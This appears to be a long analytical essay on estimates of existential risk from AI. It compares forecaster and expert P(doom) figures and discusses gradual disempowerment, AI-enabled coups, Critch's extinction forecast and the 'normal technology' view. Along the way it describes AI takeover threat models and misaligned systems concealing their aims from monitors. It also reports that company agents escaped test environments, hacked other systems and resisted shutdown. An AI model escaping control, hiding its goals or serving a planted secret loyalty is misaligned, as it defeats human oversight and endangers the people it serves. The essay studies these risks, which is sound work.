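| Outcome by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
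|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| AI causes extinction on purpose | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction by accident | 0.01% | 3% |
| Population falls by more than half | 1% | 5% |
| Misery, mainly because people misuse AI | 4% | 2% |
| Misery, mainly because of misaligned AI or accidents | 2.5% | 1% |

The sceptics' figures add up to about 7.6%, of which misery accounts for 6.5 percentage points and extinction for less than 0.1. The concerned group mostly feared extinction and thought misery less likely than the sceptics did. They were also more hopeful, giving a 38% chance that by 2100 powerful AI would be in use and people in the typical country would rate their lives above 8 out of 10, compared with the sceptics' 13.5%.

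The table below gives participants' estimates of the chance that any of the six outcomes would happen over longer periods. The last column converts the sceptics' answers into a rough yearly risk, assuming none of the harms has happened yet.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics | Sceptics, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 0.10% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% | 0.14% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% | 0.03% |
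| Never in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% | |

The medians in the sceptics' column add up to about 110%, so they can't be combined reliably. Still, 7.6% by 2100 is almost three times the 2.7% that a constant risk would give, so the sceptics expected more than an even share of the danger from this wider set of harms to fall this century. The wider harms are therefore enough to explain the gap between 0.12% and 2.7%, without assuming that the danger comes later. Some sceptics may well have expected the risk of extinction to grow after 2100, as James did, but the researchers didn't ask about extinction separately for the later periods.

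The two groups also agree less than their similar figures of 30% and 40% suggest. The concerned group's 40% is mostly the chance of extinction within a lifetime. The sceptics' 30% is spread over centuries and, at least until 2100, is mostly the chance that people will lead miserable lives, so someone could accept either forecast and reject the other.

Many of the sceptics found their own risk estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". But their views aren't cross-cutting under the working test. They expected AI to overtake humans late, change to be gradual, alignment to be solvable and society to respond, which is close to the "late, easy, slow, safe" package. Only their long-run estimate seems not to fit, and it covers a broader question than P(doom) usually does.

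### The forecasters' record on AI since then

The argument for trusting the sceptics over the experts is based on the sceptics' forecasting record. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that the experts in the 2022 tournament were probably too pessimistic. Superforecasters who are generally too optimistic find out when their forecasts fail, but experts who are too pessimistic may never be corrected in the same way. People who saw more danger from AI also tended to see more danger from unrelated sources, which suggests that temperament influences their estimates. It could influence the estimates of unusually calm people as well as unusually worried ones.

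Rosenberg and colleagues point out that most evidence on how well such forecasters perform comes from geopolitical questions about the next two years or less. In one comparison of superforecasters with other people, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Nobody has shown that anyone can forecast technology decades ahead, and many participants called their own long-run answers highly speculative.

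The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores forecasts on 38 of the tournament's questions, whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Both underestimated short-term AI progress, superforecasters more so, as the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains. For example, superforecasters had expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts in 2030, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

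These forecasters did worse in later results. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less. Several of the forecasts come from LEAP, a three-year panel of all three groups that the institute launched in 2025.

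Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel predicted. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that figure by July.

Forecasters are sometimes more accurate than this. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that in a survey about progress during 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, which was almost exactly right. The same forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Forecasts for a single year leave less room for error than forecasts for 2100, and these respondents weren't a panel of superforecasters.

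Todd also found that most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. This partly supports the sceptics' belief that adoption takes time. Overall, though, the evidence suggests that people like the sceptics underestimate how fast AI's abilities will grow. This evidence isn't a direct test of the nine superforecasters in the debate, since the later panel may have included few or none of them.

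### Wrong about speed or wrong about danger

A forecaster who is wrong about how quickly AI learns mathematics can still be right that it won't kill everyone. No result so far can settle whether it will, because the concerned group's 20% forecast and the sceptics' 0.12% are both consistent with everyone still being alive in 2026.

The sceptics' own figures give a rough idea of how much an error about speed would matter. Suppose everything they expect from AI happens 50 years sooner, so that what they expect by 2150 happens by 2100. If their 12% for the 22nd century is spread evenly, the risk of severe harm by 2100 rises from 7.6% to about 14%. If everything happens a century sooner, it rises to about 20%, still well below the concerned group's 35%. The true effect could be larger, because the sceptics were counting on society to react, and faster change would leave less time for that.

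If AI is improving much faster than sceptics expected, they should raise their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe at least a little, because faster progress weakens one of their stated reasons for a low estimate, that 2100 is too soon for AI dangerous enough to cause extinction. In 2023 the median sceptic said that AI solving new mathematics problems would not change their estimate. AI has since solved hundreds of them, so a sceptic could keep the same estimate without contradicting that answer, but doing so seems too stubborn.

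Misjudging how fast AI will advance can also mean misjudging how dangerous it is. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported on a survey of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters, who thought recent AI abilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. Most of the experts had expected AI to reach one critical threshold no earlier than 2030, but it had done so by early 2025. Because the danger depended directly on an ability, expecting that ability too late meant underestimating the present risk. The misuse of AI is also closer to what the sceptics feared than a takeover is.

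To become more worried about an AI takeover, the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in the real world. The question expected to bring the two groups closest together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. The researchers estimated that learning the answer would remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical pair from opposite groups. Even if the answer were yes, the median sceptic would put the chance of existential catastrophe at no more than about 1%, though Gus and another sceptic would go up to 5%.

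The Hugging Face incident of 2026 is closer to this kind of evidence than any mathematical proof is, since another of the debate's questions counted autonomous hacking as a form of power-seeking. It should worry the sceptics more than the benchmark scores do, because it bears on how AI will behave as well as what it is capable of. But it was a small warning that people noticed, so it doesn't refute the sceptics' belief that society will get warnings and respond.

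It is also debatable how much weight the sceptics' low estimates deserve. When the Forecasting Research Institute posted a summary of the debate online, one reader suggested that the concerned group relied on long theoretical arguments simply because it was predicting a break with history. Another replied that such arguments are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is a very strong sign that this one isn't good enough. That reply is less convincing now that those records include forecasts about AI. Superforecasters have several times predicted too little change in AI, and their expectation of slow change was one of the main reasons the argument failed to persuade them.

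During the debate, one sceptic noticed a problem of this sort in their own estimate of existential catastrophe, which was 0.000001%, or one in 100 million. They thought there was about an even chance that events in the next seven years would change their mind, and that if so, the estimate would almost certainly go up. They then realised that a forecaster who expects to be persuaded in one direction should already have moved that way, so they multiplied the estimate by ten, and later by ten again.

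## Can alignment be hard and the outcome good, or alignment easy and the outcome bad?

The sceptical forecasters in the 2023 debate thought that developers could align AI and that society would react to early signs of danger. A person can believe one without the other. Cleo, one of the three invented people in the example of conditional risk, thinks alignment will probably fail but trusts society to contain the result 95% of the time, so her conditional risk is only 4%. Someone else might expect developers to make AI do exactly what its owners want, but still expect a disaster because of what the owners want or what happens to everybody else. Real examples of Cleo's view are much harder to find than real examples of this second view.

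### Could, should and probably will

To hold Cleo's view, you have to predict that society, and governments in particular, will probably stop dangerous AI. Many people say that governments could or should stop it, but someone can believe both, and even campaign for a ban, while expecting the campaign to fail.

Most advocates of a halt argue for one without predicting that it will happen. Yudkowsky and Soares call for a ban on superintelligence, but that doesn't mean they expect one. Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, argued in 2022 that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down too quickly, since societies have held back other technologies. She was arguing that a slowdown is possible and worth trying. Scott Alexander does give a forecast, but he puts the chance of a negotiated pause at only 15%.

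Commenters on the researcher Andrew Critch's post *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024) made the same distinction. One thought that even a one-year pause would greatly improve humanity's chances, but expected people to keep finding excuses not to have one. Another thought that governments would eventually have to confiscate powerful personal computers and inspect each other's secret military sites, and doubted they would do this, however frightened they were. Byrnes has a similar worry about regulating AI that needs little computing power.

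McLean asked safety experts to imagine a world where their field's work had prevented a catastrophe, and to say what had worked. Many mentioned sensible regulation. But McLean had asked them to assume success, so we can't tell from their answers whether they expected it. One of the experts, David Krueger, thought the underlying problem was that people are very bad at global coordination. He pointed out that scientists have agreed about climate change for 40 or 50 years, but there has been no effective joint action.

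### People who come close

The philosopher Toby Ord has stated something like both beliefs. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he put the risk of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at 10% over the next 100 years. He explained the figure in *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He gave a 50% chance that people would build something more intelligent than humanity in that time, and a 20% chance that they would then lose control of their future. He didn't go lower than 20% because the people working on alignment were finding it extremely difficult and weren't very hopeful.

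Ord's estimate already allows for the substantial efforts he thought people would probably make as the risks grew. He wrote in the book that his figures would have been much higher if he had assumed business as usual. He compared humanity's situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and thought we would remove one before pulling the trigger. With six chambers, that lowers the risk from one in three to one in six, his figure for all existential risks this century. So he seems to have expected these efforts to remove about half of the total risk.

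He doesn't estimate the risk from AI without a response, but if AI is typical, his 10% would have been about 20%. That shows some trust in society, though far less than Cleo has. The response he had in mind also includes alignment research, so not all of the improvement would come from governments.

He also told Wiblin and colleagues that people might finish building an AI even if it were clearly likely to kill them. He compared this to nuclear weapons, which countries built partly because they were so destructive. If the evidence is unclear, he said, some developers will put the risk at 50% and others at 2%, and the ones who think it's small will go ahead.

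Four years later, in *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reviewed his earlier claim that humanity would unite against a clear and present danger. When Covid came, people united for a few months, then divided along the usual national and political lines. He found spending on defences against future pandemics disappointing in the UK and worse in the US.

Governments did more about AI than Ord might have feared. Within about 16 months, the US restricted exports of advanced chips to China, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the US and UK set up safety institutes. But the race between companies got worse over the same period. He called the overall picture for AI mixed and said his risk figures hadn't moved far.

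Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now leads the research organisation LawZero, looks like another candidate. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, reports that he had become more optimistic "by a big margin", but the reason was his own technical research. A few weeks later, in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he sounded more like Cleo. He said that growing evidence of danger makes him more optimistic that countries will work together, because an agreement is in their rational interest. Asked whether anyone would solve alignment in time, he answered, "I really don't know."

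Bengio had become more optimistic about cooperation, but he didn't expect that month's AI summit in India to produce a treaty. By July he was warning that AI was developing faster than the institutions meant to oversee it, according to GZERO Media (2026).

Holden Karnofsky, whom Ngo puts in the Constellation cluster, is a different kind of near miss. In 2023 he gave humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field stopped growing and had no surprising insights. His hope starts with AI at around human level, which he thinks might be easy to align, though it might also be fiendishly hard. If it's easy, aligned systems could greatly outnumber misaligned ones and could do alignment research, fix the security holes that a misaligned AI would use, or demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments agree to monitor AI development.

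Karnofsky expects society to handle AI badly, ignoring good ideas and adopting standards that companies can get around. But he thinks flawed measures may still work, just as a bed net with holes may still prevent malaria. His hope depends on early alignment being fairly easy, and on luck as well as moderate effort, so his view differs from Cleo's. He also meant the comparison to encourage people to work harder, since he thinks small improvements could change the outcome.

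Kapoor and Narayanan also come close to Cleo's views, but their confidence that society will cope depends on AI changing the world slowly. Adelstein gives a 60% chance that people would shut AI down after a near miss, but he is also optimistic about alignment. No prominent writer seems to hold all three of Cleo's views: that powerful AI will come soon, that alignment will probably fail, and that society will almost always cope.

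The harder people think alignment is, the more extraordinary the response they think it will take. The main reason is probably that a government can require companies to use an expensive safety method, but it can't require a method that nobody has. If alignment is merely expensive, ordinary regulation might be enough. If nobody knows how to do it, the safe policy is not to build the AI at all, and every country capable of building it has to keep to that policy until someone finds a solution.

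The same observations can also make people pessimistic about both. If you see companies racing ahead despite their own leaders' warnings of disaster, you may conclude that they will rush alignment research and that nobody is likely to stop them. People who trust governments to contain misaligned AI have less reason to spend their careers on AI risk or write about it, so Cleo's view may be more common among the public than among people who publish on the subject.

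### What governments did in 2026

Events in 2026 partly test the belief that governments will act, and those in the US support it least. On 14 September President Trump called the fear that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax". Three weeks later he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence. In November he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't put the US far behind China, but later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

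Trump's tone therefore changed more than his policy did. Stopping a company from building a dangerous system would need regulation that is robust by almost any definition, and the leading companies are based in the US.

Chinese officials have been more willing to discuss loss of control. On 3 November China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of a system's life. The same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that leading models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It also said that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival.

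Such a warning in an official journal makes an agreement between China and the US easier to imagine, but it doesn't commit China to one. Ord's point about nuclear weapons applies here too. A government can believe that a technology is extremely dangerous and conclude that it had better not come second.

The EU has the most legal power to act. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the law doesn't cover such tests, because it exempts research.

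Someone who trusts institutions would have predicted roughly this official response to a visible failure. But the response came after the failure, and a fine of 3% of turnover might do little to deter a company that thinks it is close to superintelligence. A company can also train a model in the US without selling it in Europe.

The 2026 evidence somewhat supports the view that governments will react to incidents. It gives much less support to Cleo's 95%, because none of these steps has stopped anyone from training a more capable model.

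### Losing influence while AI works as intended

People who think the outcome could be bad even if alignment succeeds have in mind the last term in the formula, catastrophe without misalignment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes one way this could happen. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well mainly because they can't run without people.

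People influence society deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting companies, but Kulveit and colleagues think their less deliberate influence matters more. For over a century, about 60% of US economic output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of output. Most people have money to spend because companies need their work, and that spending gives companies a reason to make what people want. If AI does the work instead, most people will have less to spend, and companies will have less reason to make things for them.

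Competition would drive the change. A company that lets AI make decisions quickly would beat one that waits for a manager to check each decision. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, and so become easier to replace.

States similarly depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Governments that live on oil revenue already tend to be less answerable to their citizens, and a government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be too. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, which limits even dictators. An AI security force might never refuse, and might be able to predict and prevent protests.

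Culture is the least obvious of the three. Until now a harmful ideology has needed living people to spread it, so one that destroyed its followers tended to die out. AI could spread ideas without that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example, "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Conversations with Sydney that people shared online became part of the training data for later models. Models from other companies now reproduce the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

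One of these systems may not be able to correct another. For example, a state could tax AI companies and pay everybody an income, but this would make people dependent on the state just as the state was ceasing to depend on them. This would move the problem from the economy to politics, where people would have less power to solve it.

In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but no longer decide anything important. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford to live. Kulveit and colleagues count permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe in either case, and think it could plausibly lead to extinction, though they don't put a probability on it. Every AI might be following its instructions, so they conclude that aligning individual systems is "not sufficient".

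The part of this argument about ordinary workers is more convincing than the part about humanity as a whole. If AI is obedient and people own it, the money that used to go to workers will go to the owners. They are people too, and companies would still have reason to serve them. The result would be extreme inequality, and perhaps tyranny, but some humans would still be in charge. For everyone to lose influence, the owners would also have to hand their decisions to AI and be unable to take them back. Competition could push them to do so, since AI may work too fast for anyone to supervise closely. But an owner whose AI truly obeys can still tell it to stop, even if stopping is expensive.

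*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they also assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose their power. Yet the loss of millions of jobs might well bring down governments or lead to attacks on data centres, and either could interrupt the process. Such upheaval wouldn't necessarily help ordinary people, though, because it could also give a small group the chance to take control.

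### Obedient AI in the hands of a few

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson et al., 2025) describes how a small group could use AI to seize power. Seizing power normally takes the help of many soldiers and officials, who may refuse. With enough capable AI, a leader wouldn't need them. A head of state might deploy military AI loyal to one person, or a developer might hide a secret loyalty in systems that the government later relied on. A company might also keep the most capable AI for itself. These plans become more reliable as developers get better at making AI obey.

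Bengio now takes this danger at least as seriously as misalignment. In April 2026 he told Wiblin that an AI-powered dictatorship is probably more likely than loss of control. Such a regime might eventually rule the whole world, and he thinks it would be much harder to remove than fascism or the Soviet Union, because AI would be very good at watching people and shaping their opinions.

He changed his ranking because he believes he has found a way to avoid loss of control. Developers currently train a model to predict what a person would say next and then to please its users. He would instead train a model to judge how likely a statement is to be true. Like a weather model, it would have no goals of its own. It could first check the actions of other AIs by estimating how likely each one is to cause harm. Later, developers could turn it into an agent by asking it which actions would achieve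 a user's goal safely.

Bengio says he can show mathematically that, under certain conditions, such an AI is extremely unlikely to do harm of its own accord. His claim doesn't cover harm by people who use the AI, and he points out that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the safeguards. He therefore wants countries to agree to develop AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate each other.

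Bengio's comparison of the two dangers depends on companies adopting his method. By April LawZero had raised about $35 million, but training a full-scale model this way would cost billions. If the leading companies keep their current methods, he no longer has that reason to be less worried about loss of control. He called letting untrusted AI design its successors the most dangerous bet of all, and Amodei says this is already beginning to happen.

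A coup could also make an AI takeover more likely. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it a great deal and can't easily have people monitor it. It would then be much easier for a misaligned AI to take power. Preventing coups would therefore reduce both risks, whereas making AI more obedient would reduce the risk of an AI takeover but might make coups more likely.

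### Critch's economy without people

Most people who worry about these outcomes don't give probabilities, but in October 2024 Critch put the chance of human extinction from AI at 85%. Most of that probability didn't depend on losing control of an early AGI.

| Outcome | Chance | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| People lose control of one of the first AGIs and go extinct | 35% | 28 of the 35 points fall before 2030, with everyone dead before 2040 |
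| People keep control at first, gradually cede it to AGI and go extinct | 50% | 40 of the 50 points fall in 2030–2040, with the last people dying in 2040–2050 |
| People survive | 15% | |

The first two outcomes don't overlap, so their probabilities can be added. Critch's forecast also implies a 65% chance of avoiding the first outcome and, if it is avoided, a 77% chance of the second (50/65). If researchers found a perfect way to keep control of the first AGIs, and the rest of the forecast stayed the same, the total risk would fall only from 85% to 77%.

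Critch expects companies to automate one industry after another until machines can run an economy without human workers or customers. People would then die from that economy's side effects, such as pollution, resource depletion or war. He thinks between 1% and 10% of people would willingly let this happen, an attitude he calls successionism because it accepts machines as humanity's successors. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he estimates that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, are comfortable with causing human extinction for the sake of other goals. An AI that perfectly obeyed one of these developers could therefore still help cause extinction.

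His solution is to protect industries that would have no purpose without people, such as healthcare, farming and education. Humanity would act like a trade lobby, using those industries' money and political influence to keep the economy working for people. This is why he works on AI for healthcare.

One of Critch's readers objected that AI able to run a whole economy would also bring weapons able to kill everyone quickly, so industry would not have time to kill people slowly. Critch agreed that a fast loss of control was the more likely cause of any extinction by 2035, but his slower scenario runs until 2050. Another reader argued that machines can multiply so quickly that anything specific to humans, including healthcare, would soon be a tiny part of the economy. That is a serious problem for Critch's solution, because a tiny industry would have little power to protect anyone.

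His 50% also needs more support than he gives it. His evidence that successionists exist comes from informal conversations within his own field. Even if he is right about them, 90% or more of people would be against extinction, and he has to explain why they would fail to prevent it. He mainly argues that competition will be too strong for them, which may be true but doesn't obviously make extinction more likely than not.

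Critch has a very high P(doom) but thinks that people will probably keep control of the first AGIs. He isn't a pure example of someone who thinks alignment is easy and the outcome bad, because his 35% estimate for loss of control alone is high.

### Would aligned AI help people resist?

Another of Critch's readers gave what is probably the best reply to all these scenarios. People who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's money and political power, so the hard part would be recognising that it was coming and agreeing on what to do. Capable, honest AI could help with both, and if the decline took years, people would have plenty of time to use it.

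Kulveit and colleagues anticipated a version of this objection. They say people might not notice in time, and noticing might not be enough. Companies that profited from replacing people would spend some of their growing wealth to influence politicians and the public. The early signs could also be misleading. In a simple model in the paper, wages rise for a while as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. If that's right, the economy would look healthiest when people still had the most power to change course.

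AI advice also helps whoever asks for it. A citizens' group could use an aligned AI to work out that its members were losing influence, while a company used a better one to plan its lobbying. Knowing the truth doesn't remove the competition either. Each company might learn from an honest AI that it would go bankrupt if it slowed down alone. Changing that would require a binding agreement, which AI could help people negotiate and monitor, but Krueger's example of climate change shows how long people can agree about a problem without solving it.

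The reply works best against Critch's scenario, because almost nobody wants extinction and an economy that was starting to kill people would be hard to miss. This is a good reason to think his 50% is too high. The reply is less convincing against milder disempowerment, in which people live well and may see nothing to resist. It is weakest against a coup, which could be over quickly and might leave the most capable AI with the people who carried it out. The reply therefore depends on many people having access to good AI, and Bengio wants countries to share control over it partly to avoid such a concentration of power.

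### How the difficulty of alignment affects society's response

Cleo puts the conditional risk from misaligned AI at 4%. If alignment fails 10% of the time, the risk stays at 4% if society fails in 40% of those cases (0.1 × 0.4). If alignment fails 80% of the time, as Cleo expects, society can fail in only 5% of those cases (0.8 × 0.05). So a person who becomes more pessimistic about alignment needs to become much more confident in institutions to keep the same estimate.

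There is one good reason why they might. If alignment is hard, developers may see more failures while AI is still too weak to do much harm, and those failures could frighten people into acting. The Hugging Face incident had a small effect of this kind on the company heads. But it matters a great deal whether the failures are visible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that society stops 90% of the misaligned systems that give a clear warning and 20% of those that don't:

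| | Alignment fails | Failures that give a warning | Society fails, given misalignment | Conditional risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, mostly visible | 80% | 90% | 17% | 14% |
| Hard, half visible | 80% | 50% | 45% | 36% |
| Easier, mostly hidden | 30% | 20% | 66% | 20% |

Here the world with easier alignment is more dangerous than the one where alignment usually fails but nearly always with warning. Someone with Cleo's view therefore needs reasons both to trust governments and to expect misaligned AI to reveal itself early. More capable AI may be better at hiding its aims, so even if today's systems give warnings, later systems may not.

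People who worry about disempowerment or coups have the opposite problem, because if alignment goes well, AI will cause fewer alarming incidents and governments and companies will be more willing to give it control. If an AI never disobeys, its behavior gives nobody a reason to stop using it, even if the person it obeys is preparing to seize power.

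## Can AI advance fast while society changes slowly?

How soon people might lose influence to AI depends partly on how quickly companies and governments hand work over to it. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think the handover will take decades, even if the technology keeps improving quickly. In November 2026 they and fellow AI researcher Rishi Bommasani founded the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL) to study the question. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect rapid progress, but argue that people and organisations will change more slowly and so set the pace of its effects.

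### The two-by-two chart

Their chart sorts views on two scales: how seriously someone takes AI's potential to transform society, and how seriously they take bottlenecks. Bottlenecks are whatever delays the effects of AI's capabilities on society, such as regulation, professional habits or the time an experiment takes.

| | Takes bottlenecks lightly | Takes bottlenecks seriously |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes AI's potential seriously** | Technological determinism: superintelligence will transform society by itself | STABL's view: AI is transformative, and institutions affect how fast and how well it changes things |
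| **Takes AI's potential lightly** | AI will change little, with or without obstacles | Defence of the status quo: technology should fit existing professions and rules |

Kapoor and colleagues put many heads of AI companies in the determinist corner because of forecasts that AI will fit a century of progress into a few years. They also put some of the industry's fiercest critics there, because those critics mostly want to slow AI itself down. Amodei and Yudkowsky could therefore both belong there. That seems unfair to Amodei, who acknowledged bottlenecks when he compared political institutions to the slow-moving Treebeard.

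Defenders of the status quo are good at spotting bottlenecks but tend to treat them as permanent. Kapoor and colleagues cite people who resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

Medicine shows how the three views differ. A determinist expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. A defender of the status quo answers that clinical trials take years, and often says no more. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials take years but ask whether they could be faster, for example if computer simulations replaced some of the testing or regulators changed their procedures.

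They think too few people ask such questions, because those who take the technology seriously and those who take the bottlenecks seriously have split into opposing camps. They give no count to support this, and as founders of a new organisation they have a reason to describe its niche as nearly empty. They acknowledge that other people and organisations are in it too.

### How the position developed

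*AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan's April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes how AI could advance fast while society changes slowly. It separates the invention of new methods from their application in products and from people's adoption of those products. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with a new language model, a legal research tool that uses it, and law firms widely adopting the tool. Different factors limit the speed of each stage. For example, factories had to reorganise to benefit from electricity. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan added that slow adoption can hold back the earlier stages, because AI now needs to learn by doing.

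The forecast of slow change therefore never depended on AI progress stalling. In September 2025, the *AI as Normal Technology* newsletter said that readers shouldn't become more sympathetic to the thesis when a new model disappoints, or less sympathetic when there is a breakthrough.

Kapoor and Narayanan have changed their views more on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds better AI. In the same newsletter, they explained that they had barely discussed RSI because improving an AI's design can't remove obstacles outside the AI. They also thought the field was very far from achieving RSI, though they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if someone did.

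By July 2026 Narayanan was taking recursive self-improvement (RSI) seriously, though he wasn't "losing sleep over it". In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" something like RSI broke the pattern. In September he suggested regulating "full RSI", a closed loop without enough human oversight, because people could lose control there. By November, measuring progress towards RSI was the first item on STABL's research agenda.

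The 2026 statement also calls for much more government action than the 2025 essay. The essay argued that keeping control of AI wouldn't take "drastic policy interventions", while the statement says that adapting to AI will take "dramatic institutional change". These claims don't contradict each other, because control and adaptation are different goals. Both texts recommend resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb shocks and adapt to them. Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on alignment or on keeping models from people who would misuse them.

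This position combines the rapid progress and AI-driven research expected in one familiar set of views with the gradual effects expected in the other. People who hold it trust institutions only if those institutions reform, which makes it less reassuring than the usual "slow, safe" view.

Whether Narayanan's view passes the working test for a cross-cutting position depends on what AGI means. He agrees that AGI is already here in one sense, because today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades even if they never improved. By that definition, he has the shortest possible timelines but doesn't share the views on takeoff and society's response that usually go with them. However, he thinks humanlike AI is still a very long way off. If AGI means humanlike AI, he has long timelines and mostly holds the usual accompanying views.

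### Direction, speed and scale

The philosophy blogger Dan Williams offers another way to take a package apart. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a "superintelligence perspective" made up of three claims, each of which combines a direction with a speed and scale. Separated, they look roughly like this:

| Claim | Direction | Speed and scale |
|---|---|---|
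| Self-improvement | AI does more of the work of building AI | Within a few years it does most of it, and progress becomes dramatically faster |
| Superintelligence | AI surpasses people at more mental tasks | AI soon far surpasses the best people at virtually all of them |
| Transformation | AI changes how people live | AI brings perhaps a century of technological progress in a decade |

Williams leans towards scepticism, partly because changes this large and fast almost never happen, but thinks that the best sceptical arguments count only against the last column and that none is decisive. One reason for caution about scepticism is that AI's progress on software tasks has sped up. The length of the tasks that AI completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people, has doubled every three to four months since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period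 since 2019. That is 8- to 16-fold growth a year instead of about threefold.

Someone who accepts only the middle column still has a lot to worry about. If AI advances in the same direction more slowly, the danger may just come later, as in the invented example of Ben. The extra time makes people safer only if they use it. Gradual disempowerment can happen without a sudden jump. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) similarly doubts that AI safety debates should centre on whether an explosion is near.

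Scale and speed affect the risk differently, although Williams puts them together. If AI is uneven and less powerful than people fear, it may never be able to overpower humanity, so the risk is lower at any date.

Williams also argues that sceptics must allow for being wrong. Suppose someone gives the full superintelligence perspective a 10% chance, but thinks catastrophe would be 30% likely if it were true. That alone implies a 3% risk of catastrophe, which is higher than Adelstein's total for misaligned AI.

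Kapoor and Narayanan don't fully accept even the direction of the second claim. In 2025 they called the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. Narayanan argues that learning and tools limit most human performance more than biology does, so better AI makes people more capable too. He also thinks no intelligence can exceed certain limits on some tasks, such as predicting the exact weather a year ahead.

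### Could AI remove the bottlenecks itself?

If AI becomes capable enough, it might remove the obstacles that are expected to slow it down. It could build robots to run experiments, predict which drugs will fail before anyone takes them, and start new companies that have no old habits to change. If one country's laws slowed AI down, another country might relax its own to get ahead.

There are early signs that AI can advance fast while society changes slowly. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes laboratories where AI and robots work around the clock on battery chemistry and cancer therapies but, as the title suggests, still need people.

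AI research is the most promising place for such a process to start, because AI companies don't have to wait for anyone else to adopt their tools. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) argues that the field also has plenty of measurable targets, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. AI could therefore become very good at AI research while remaining bad at most jobs, and then use that skill to build systems that are good at everything. Patel expects a single year to bring as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and expects superintelligence by 2030.

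Narayanan replies that "RSI" covers very different achievements. An AI might try thousands of small changes to a model and keep the ones that work, which researchers have automated for years. Or it might replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve AI. His team tests the second possibility by giving agents a few thousand dollars and a research problem whose solution people have found but not yet published. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' first papers. These results predate much of the autumn's progress, so they are better evidence about the models of the time than about a lasting limit.

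Narayanan's more general answer is that the bottlenecks are external, so nobody can remove them by computation alone. Clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10–15 years. The effect of such a bottleneck is easy to calculate. If AI makes a share *p* of a job *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

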